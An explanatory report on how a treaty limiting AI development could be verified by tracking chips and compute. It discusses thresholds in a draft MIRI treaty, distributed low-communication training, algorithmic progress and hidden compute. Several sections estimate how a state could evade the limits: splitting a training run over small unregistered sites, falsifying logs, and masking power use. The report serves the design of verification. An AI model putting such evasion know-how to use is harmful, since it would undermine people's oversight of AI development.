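# Challenges for AI Treaty Verification: Distributed Training, Algorithmic Progress and Hidden Compute

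## How would an AI treaty be verified by tracking compute?

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. A treaty limiting the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would need verification for the same reason nuclear treaties did, because a state that stops while a rival secretly continues may end up worse off than if neither had signed. No such treaty exists. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the British government called on 30 November for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, but none of its four proposed guardrails limits the scale of AI development. Researchers have nonetheless worked out in some detail how states might verify such a limit. Most of their plans rely on tracking compute, meaning the chips that run AI and the amount of calculation they do. Inspectors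 would find the chips, then confirm that nobody is using them for a prohibited training run.

Four things could defeat these plans. A state might spread one training run over many small sites. Better methods might make dangerous capabilities achievable with less compute. Developers might gain capability by using more compute to run a model instead of to train it. And a state might keep undeclared chips.

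### Why chips are the target

AI development needs chips, data and algorithms. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost and send them across a border undetected. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can count them, read their serial numbers and put a camera in the room where they are kept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), argues that this makes states' controls on chips easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms.

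Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to produce advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them. New chips are therefore comparatively easy to track from the factory. The existing stock, which the paper puts at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, is harder to track because no central registry recorded the chips as they were sold.

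The comparison between AI chips and uranium, common in this literature, holds only in part. An AI chip looks like any other computer part from a distance, and the same chip can train a dangerous model or run an ordinary chatbot. There is also no sharp line between AI chips and other chips. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so a treaty has to cover these cards, limit what they can do, or accept that some AI work escapes it.

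### Units and limits

What states care about is what a model can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas a quantity of calculation is something a treaty can specify in advance. The most capable models also tend to be those with the largest training runs, which makes training compute a useful though imperfect proxy in MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that favors halting work on superintelligence.)

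Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. Pre-training, the first and usually most compute-intensive phase of building a model, teaches it general patterns from a very large body of data. Shorter post-training phases then adapt the model. Inference means running the trained model to get outputs. Clusters of chips are measured by speed, usually in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a law or treaty regulates or bans a training run or a cluster.

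MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, not only pre-training runs. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and smaller runs would need no approval. Post-training would have a stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP, which would also cover further training of models that predate the treaty.

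Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Parties would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body certified its destruction. A party that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the site.

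Simple division connects the limit on training to the limit on clusters. The time T that a run takes is

T = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N the number of chips, s the speed of each and u the share of that speed achieved in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 16 H100s working in the faster 8-bit format (roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second each) at 50 percent utilization. Such a cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. An owner who stays just inside the cluster limit could thus carry out a run that should have had approval, but would need great patience to carry out a banned one. Ten thousand H100s would get there in about 28 hours.

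*Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, already recommended 10^24 FLOP as the starting threshold for a moratorium. The proposals that *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews set thresholds from 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10^24 threshold below the frontier to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

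Existing laws set higher thresholds than the draft treaty, with lighter consequences. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which triggers extra evaluation and reporting duties. California's SB 53 applies its transparency and incident-reporting rules from 10^26 FLOP. Neither law bans training at these levels. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about 20 years to reach the European threshold and 200 to reach the Californian one, so regulators enforcing these laws can ignore small clusters. Inspectors enforcing the draft treaty would have to account for them, and its drafters expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to police.

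### The two-step argument

All such schemes rest on the idea that governments can rule out secret dangerous AI development if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and can verify that those chips are being used for something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) makes roughly this argument.

No search will find every chip, so the first step assumes that the missing chips are too few to do harm. Hidden compute, meaning AI chips or data centers that a party has not declared, increases the number of missing chips. If algorithmic progress reduces the calculation needed for the same capability each year, a quantity of missing chips that was harmless when the treaty was signed can become dangerous even if no one acquires more. Distributed training, in which chips at several separate sites train one model, undermines the hope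 that scattered chips cannot do the work of a large data center.

The second step assumes that verifiers can tell permitted work from prohibited work, and that the permitted work is safe. Scher and Thiergart describe one version, compute accounting, in which a data center records what its chips did and verifiers check parts of the record by rerunning the work on hardware both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Distributed training weakens this argument because the unexplained hours at each of many sites may look trivial even when their total is not. Inference-time scaling, which means getting better results from a model by using more compute each time it runs, can raise capability even when the records are accurate and the activity is permitted.

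Research on checking declared chips often takes for granted the earlier step of finding all the chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) leaves open how much of the world's chip stock its checks would cover. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design equipment to expose undeclared work in known data centers, but they place undeclared data centers outside their scope. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and likewise found that the proposals focused more on controlling chips already being monitored than on finding the rest.

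### Three reports and their adversaries

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is the most accessible catalog of ways to detect unauthorized training runs and data centers. It sorts ten methods by the cooperation each one requires. National technical means need no consent from the suspected state, access-dependent methods need its permission, and hardware-dependent methods need an agreement that involves chip makers. The paper also gives an example of how each method could be evaded.

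| Group | Method | What it examines | Example of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling and heat | Concealing the site |
| | Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders | Secrecy, small staff |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use of large clusters | Masking the power use |
| | Customs data | Imports of chips and components | Domestic or older chips |
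| | Financial intelligence | Large hardware purchases | Shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Chips, logs, security | Hidden hardware, false logs |
| | Chip factory inspections | Type and quantity of output | Undeclared production |
| | AI developer inspections | Code, records, interviews | Concealed code |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | Whereabouts of each chip | False location signals |
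| | Chip-based reporting | Prohibited uses of a chip | Altered firmware, distributed training |

Wasil and colleagues expect each method to detect some violations that others miss. For instance, power use may reveal a concealed building that satellites miss. That is plausible, but they do not estimate the resources needed to defeat several methods at once, and they leave to future work exercises in which one team plays the cheating state. States have used satellites, customs records and financial intelligence for decades, whereas the two hardware-dependent methods still need development. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a similar difference in maturity two years later, rating on-site inspection as established and locating a chip by the delay in its replies to trusted servers as novel.

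Scher and Thiergart define the potential violator more explicitly. They ask how the governments of the United States and China could each verify that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement, and they assume a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and may spend billions more on defeating verification. A method of cheating can therefore be plausible even if companies today find it too expensive. Scher and Thiergart accordingly want verification and enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by multiple orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long.

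Scher and Thiergart examine three policy goals. Two of them, locating AI compute and verifying that known compute is not performing a large training run, correspond to the two steps above. The third is to verify that a model evaluation is authentic, so that a state cannot submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. They judge that many agreements could likely be verified even at short notice, given worldwide political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Most of the technical mechanisms still need years of research. Until they are ready, verification would have to rely on physical access, with inspectors counting chips and cameras monitoring them.

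### Checking computations without seeing them

The MIRI report lists distributed training and algorithmic progress as core problems. In the AIGI report, Harack and colleagues instead assume the worst about both from the start and ask what would still work. They assume that training a large model across several data centers will be only slightly less efficient, so verification has to reach small sites as well as large ones, and that algorithms may improve fast. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that future treaties may have to govern even those uses in detail.

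These last assumptions rule out showing inspectors everything, so the AIGI scheme relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string computed from data. It does not reveal the data, but a verifier can use it to confirm that data the operator produces later is unchanged, because altered data would not match the string. While a data center works, inspected equipment generates commitments to its code, its models' parameters and its other data, and the verifying state receives only these strings. For each check of a computation, the operator sends the underlying data in encrypted form to a neutral data center that the parties have built and secured together. Programs there confirm that the data matches the commitments and test whether the computation followed the rules. The verifying state learns only the result of the test.

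The commitments could come from "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or from new equipment that records all network traffic. The first option is quicker to introduce, but its resistance to the most sophisticated attacks is uncertain. The second uses mature technology, but Harack and colleagues say many questions remain about its cost and difficulty at scale. Overall, they conclude that states could not verify rules for data center computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

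Cankaya and colleagues have since specified a version of the network equipment that places a gateway on every link between a data center and the outside world. Verifiers would need to check only a random sample of the records that pass through it. If an operator misreports a fraction p of the records, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway is meant to keep the results of a prohibited computation from leaving the building unnoticed, but it would not stop the computation from running inside.

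Both sides have to inspect all of this equipment where it is installed and keep monitoring it. For undeclared sites, Harack and colleagues rely instead on satellite imagery and intelligence operations, which can reveal roughly what a rival has invested in chips and power but cannot reliably show what its chips are computing.

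## Can a prohibited training run be spread over many small sites?

A prohibited training run could probably be spread over many small sites if it is just above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the hardware would cost $1.6 million and that no site would be large enough to need registering. Larger runs are harder to spread, because splitting a run over more sites wastes more of its compute. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the estimated hardware cost rises to $3.8 billion, though this figure rests on much weaker evidence.

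### Why training normally needs chips close together

A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, so developers divide it among many chips. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, points out that no training step can finish until every chip has done its part. Developers also train many copies of the model in parallel on different data. After each step, the copies pool their gradients, the small corrections each copy has computed for every parameter, so that the copies stay identical.

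Spreading a training run over many sites takes a great deal of traffic between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients come to about 1.3 terabytes per step, and a step takes on the order of 10 seconds. Operators build data center networks to carry such loads, but a home connection of 100 megabits per second would need about 30 hours to send the gradients from a single step.

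A training run can be spread over distant sites if the links between them are good enough. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its Gemini models across several data centers over its own network. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how Microsoft, Google and others are building connected gigawatt-scale data centers that could train one model together. Inspectors could easily find sites of that size. Small sites on ordinary internet connections would be much harder to find, but they can only train a model together if the training method needs far less communication.

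### How low-communication training works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced such a method at Google DeepMind. DiLoCo stands for distributed low-communication training, and each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model, θ, and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site i trains its copy for H steps without contacting the others and ends up with a changed copy, θ_i.
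3. Each site computes the difference θ − θ_i, which combines the effect of all H steps in one update.
4. The sites exchange these updates and average them.
5. A second optimization procedure applies the average to the shared model, and the next round begins.

The sites communicate once every H training steps instead of at every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Douillard and colleagues tested the method on a model of 150 million parameters, with eight copies and H = 500. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same compute and data. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) Raising H from 50 to 1,000 made perplexity only 2.9 percent worse.

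Later versions also reduce what the sites send in each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo synchronizes the model in parts while training continues. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes tests in which models of up to 4 billion parameters scored about as well with this method as with conventional training. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a method called SparseLoCo, in which a site sends only the 64 largest numbers from every block of 4,096, using 14 bits for each. Each block then takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. The site adds what it left out to its next update, so most of that information still arrives later. One compressed update for the paper's 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which a site could upload in under three minutes at 100 megabits per second.

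Distributed training loses some efficiency because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares training to walking downhill. If two copies descend into neighboring valleys, their average may lie on the hill between them. This problem grows with the number of copies, although it appears to be smaller for larger models. In experiments by Douillard and colleagues, going from 16 copies to 64 quadrupled the total compute but left perplexity almost unchanged.

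Each site's limited memory further reduces efficiency. In the basic method, every site must hold a complete copy of the model, so adding sites lets the network process more data but not train a larger model. A large network of small sites therefore trains a small model on far more data than is efficient.

### A penalty that a state could afford

Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits a training run needing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They argue that a state that had decided to violate an agreement could easily pay for this, even if the split made the run 30 percent more expensive (an illustrative figure). Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal it. They conclude that verifiers should track chips from the factory onward instead of relying on finding secret data centers.

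The draft treaty's limit for unregistered sites is 16 H100-equivalents, and a site with 5,000 H100s is still about 300 times that size. Rahman, who works at MIRI, asked in a paper whether the limit is low enough. In the paper's scenario, a well-funded developer keeps every site below the limit and uses only ordinary 100-megabit connections, while a regulator actively looks for the sites.

### What would it cost?

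Rahman's model starts with the nominal compute, meaning the operations that the chips actually perform for training, and multiplies it by a series of loss factors:

C_local = C_nominal × η, where η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_local is the size of a run in a single data center that would make the same progress on the same model. C_quality is the size of a well-designed run in a single data center that would produce an equally good model.

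| Factor | Reason for the loss | Value in Rahman's model |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Sites train for H steps between exchanges | About 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compression makes the updates less accurate | 0.99 |
| η_rep | Averaging mixes copies that have drifted apart | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Sites that share one copy of the model must compress what they pass to each other | 1 if no copy is shared; 0.56 in a pessimistic case with eight stages |
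| χ | The model is too small for the compute spent on it | 0.21 to 0.98 |

The model also needs a limit on how long a run can last. While chips and methods improve and budgets grow, a very long run makes little sense, because a rival who starts later with better equipment will overtake it. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. Current rates give about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow annual growth to 6 percent for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for investment, which gives 740 days.

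The cheapest case uses two sites with 16 H100s each. In 8-bit format an H100 performs at most 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, and 740 days is 6.39 × 10^7 seconds. At full speed the two sites would therefore perform

32 × (1.98 × 10^15) × (6.39 × 10^7) = 4.05 × 10^24 operations.

C_local comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization (which reproduces Rahman's result) and the paper's efficiency factor of 0.796. The chips cost $800,000 at $25,000 each, and servers and networking double that to $1.6 million, excluding power, buildings and staff.

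| Target (FLOP) | Comparable to | Sites | η | C_quality (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act threshold | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's 2024 model | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 threshold | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

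Efficiency falls steeply as sites are added. It recovers in the last row only because the sites there share copies of the model, a different arrangement that has its own losses. Rahman estimates that distributed training at 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as training in one data center. That is far more than Scher and Thiergart's 30 percent, but any state with a serious AI program could still afford it.

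### How far the estimates can be trusted

The 10^24 case hardly depends on distributed training. A single unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at 50 percent utilization could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. By Rahman's figures, a second site would shorten this to about 19 months. The result therefore reflects the limits set in the draft treaty as much as new training methods.

Covenant-72B, a real run of nearly this size, was the largest published run of its kind when Rahman was writing. It trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over the internet. The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost half the level that the draft treaty would ban. Lidin and colleagues compared the model with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B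 scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). The comparison was not controlled, because the models' data and training recipes differed, but it shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so the sites were slightly too large to go unregistered under the draft treaty.

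The long training time is a weaker point. Rahman acknowledges that every additional month gives inspectors and informants another chance to discover the operation. The paper maintains that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but this cannot be true of the cheapest cases, which only just reach their targets in 740 days. In six months the two-site network would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. To finish in that time, an evader would need a little over three times as much hardware, and more once the losses from additional sites are counted.

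Above 10^24 FLOP, the estimates depend increasingly on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The 10^25 case uses about 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the 10^26 case about 200 times as much. Rahman considers most of the extrapolations pessimistic, and Covenant-72B did better than some of the earlier assumptions. It compressed updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, while Rahman had assumed 16-fold. Other assumptions favor the evader. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of good text without repetition, more than developers have so far managed to assemble from the open web. With more pessimistic values for the loss from sharing a model between sites, a network of 2,000 sites would have 49 percent less quality-adjusted compute.

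Passing a threshold also does not guarantee the capability that regulators associate with it. In the 10^26 case, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, but the model would be no better than one from an efficient centralized run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models is therefore hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures. Rahman replies that the quality adjustment is too harsh, because developers often train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run. This is a fair defense of moderate overtraining, but the model in the 10^26 case would get 51 times the efficient amount of training. Still, a state cheating on the draft treaty would not need to match today's frontier. A model with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted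 compute would exceed the limit its rivals were observing by a factor of about 20.

Newer runs over the internet are not necessarily larger. Pluralis' *AGORA* is training a model of only 8 billion parameters, and its live page has shown the run producing 37 percent less training output per unit of computing capacity than a centralized baseline. The long-term trend may matter more for a treaty meant to last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, inspectors could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade.

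### What would detect or deter it?

Rahman rates six countermeasures and finds none that would be highly effective against a state.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
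| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Bandwidth caps would raise the cost most if governments could impose them. At 10 megabits per second, the 10^25 run would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But such a cap is far below ordinary household speeds, and there are too many broadband customers to check. Limiting the links between declared chips is more practical, and a prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin withstood a basic attempt to use DiLoCo to get around its limits. Monitoring internet traffic is unpromising because encryption hides the content and the volume of training traffic can be lower than a household connection allows.

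The memory threshold is Rahman's main new proposal. The draft treaty originally defined a cluster's size only by its speed, so an evader could choose chips with a lot of memory for their speed and fit a larger model into each unregistered site. Under the new rule, a cluster must also be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman calculates that this would reduce the largest model that fits in one site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50 percent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), which announced the change to the draft in April, had estimated a larger increase for frontier-scale models, to nearly double the cost.

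Both figures are well below the increase of multiple orders of magnitude that Scher and Thiergart want from verification. The rule would also not affect the cheapest case, which uses two sites with exactly the permitted amount of memory. It would mainly help by making larger operations easier to discover, since more sites need more purchases, buildings and technicians. MIRI expects that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, so someone would almost certainly report it. That argument is much weaker for the two sites that Rahman estimates are needed at 10^24 FLOP, or even the 34 at 10^25.

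Harack and colleagues consider an evader who splits a large project into many small workloads and submits them to data centers that verifiers already monitor. They argue that verifiers would not have to check every workload, because random checks would be enough to catch a major attempt. For a run in 1,000 parts, checking one workload in 200 gives a 99 percent chance of examining at least one part. For a run in 34 parts, verifiers would have to check about one in eight for the same chance. The verifier must also recognize that the part belongs to a larger run, even though each part looks like a training job of permitted size. Cloud companies might notice that several such jobs were exchanging data, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cautions that this would be difficult unless the companies shared information with each other.

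Random checks and limits on links work only on declared chips, so a state can avoid both by not declaring its small sites. The memory threshold changes which clusters a state must declare, but does not ensure that the state declares them. Wasil and colleagues mention compute spread over several smaller sites only briefly, as one of the limits of national technical means.

Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that fears about distributed training are overstated because only around a dozen companies own the data centers in question, however many sites there are. This is a good argument when a government is regulating companies, because the government can question the owners instead of searching for each building. It is less reassuring when the government itself is the suspected violator.

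For undeclared sites, Rahman relies on challenge inspections, chip tracking and ordinary intelligence work, such as investigating large hardware purchases. Evidence from one site could lead to the rest. But newer forms of distributed training can continue when some sites drop out, so Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network.

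## What happens when dangerous capabilities need less training compute?

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year, because developers keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given capability. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI uses, about threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 FLOP in about four years. A state could then obtain it with a run that the draft treaty does not ban, without hiding chips or splitting the training among sites.

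### How fast is the requirement falling?

MIRI's figure goes back to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Using results from hundreds of language models, they fitted a formula in which each parameter and each token of training data counts for more in later years. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year.

If a capability needs C₀ today and the requirement falls by a factor r each year, the capability will need only C₁ after t years, where

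t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log(r)

| Annual fall in compute needed | Years for 10^26 FLOP to become 10^24 | What a 10^24 FLOP run is worth after five years, in today's FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 10^29 |

Rahman assumes the lowest of these rates for a world in which a treaty slows research. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the highest as its best guess. It counts post-training as well as pre-training and treats threefold a year as too conservative. Its 80 percent interval runs from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so the training compute needed could take anywhere from 14 months to almost seven years to fall a hundredfold.

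The interval is so wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used and few capability tests stay useful for long. The statistical models also make doubtful assumptions. Some assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that because of this error alone, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than those models estimate. A simpler comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI translates this improvement into an intermediate estimate, a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

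The cost of getting a given task done can fall because chips get cheaper or models run more efficiently, and neither changes the compute needed for training. Training compute can even rise while the cost per task falls, as when developers overtrain a small model to make it cheaper to run.

New data from OpenAI suggest that progress sped up in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pre-training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on unseen samples of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for the evaluation group METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

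This does not show that algorithmic progress is seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Converting the figure into a rate for the table would require the training compute of each model. The jump may also be a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be a measurement artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, considers this unlikely but notes that OpenAI used only a small set of test data. The new figures are a reason to plan for rates above threefold, but not to adopt any particular rate.

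### Do small runs benefit as much as large ones?

A single rate of algorithmic progress for all training runs may be misleading. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small model and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, these innovations explained less than a 10-fold gain. With other innovations from the literature included, the total was still below 100-fold.

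Most of the remainder seems to come from improvements that help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM that preceded it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They then extrapolated to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, not the largest. At that level, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

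If future innovations follow this pattern, a cap on compute would also limit what a cheating state could gain from better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which even a major algorithmic advance brings little benefit until a developer has enough compute to use it.

This helps a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP only modestly. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of that limit, and Epoch AI notes that they had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach 10^23. At that size, their results imply a 2.23-fold gain each year. Runs that the treaty permits are thus large enough to benefit from most of the known improvements, and the limit would rule out only those that help at still larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson,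 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an innovation saves 10 percent of compute at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.

Progress also continues at small scale, and much of it comes from data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Training became 12 times as efficient with better data and 3.7 times as efficient with better model recipes. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example in which the small model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. If a treaty froze large training runs,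 today's strong models would still be available for distillation.

### Lowering the threshold

The draft treaty leaves regulators little room to lower the training limit as methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP within about four years to hold capability constant. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster an owner may leave unregistered, can complete a run of that size in a week. The cluster limit would therefore have to fall as well, and at the same rate it would drop below a single H100 in two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to account for individual chips, including the best gaming cards. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, the cluster limit would take almost seven years to fall that far, which is one reason slowing research matters so much to this kind of treaty.

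Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Better training methods weaken a limit on compute, but they would not weaken a limit on loss, because a model that reached the forbidden loss would break the rule however little compute it took. The main objection, which Kaplan (2026) makes in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is that loss covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what scored well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, favor such a limit as one part of a broader regime but warn that developers could game it. All of them are discussing companies that measure their own models. Treaty inspectors would need access to a model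 to test it, so they could not test a secret one.

### Staying ahead

Another reply is that falling requirements help everyone, so those with the most compute stay ahead. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown make this argument in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better methods let more developers afford a given capability (the access effect) and let the largest developers reach capabilities nobody had before (the performance effect). These large developers will therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first and can prepare defenses before it spreads.

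This argument works poorly for a treaty that halts development. The leaders keep their advantage only if they continue training, and the draft treaty would stop them while a cheating state continued. The argument also fails if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon remains dangerous even if someone else has a better model. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems of the day are a concern.

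Secrecy could preserve a lead for a while. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the frontier, acknowledges that this would happen more slowly if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves. Smaller developers would still catch up eventually unless shared progress stopped completely.

### Restricting research

The draft treaty would also restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how states could check that nobody was doing banned research, but leaves open which research to ban. It lists 28 mechanisms, five of which are preventive measures rather than verification in the usual sense.

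| Target | Mechanisms | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | Research leaves few physical traces; polygraphs lack proven reliability |
| Declared organizations (12) | Code review by AI; resident auditors; monitoring of work devices; controlled workplaces; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from staff; review of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability | Competent cheats can sign false statements; nobody can reliably predict where research will lead; users may fool the reviewing AI; testers cannot test a secret model |
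| Declared chips (5) | Review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; monitoring for banned experiments; allowing only approved models | Only monitored chips are covered; operators can disguise their work |
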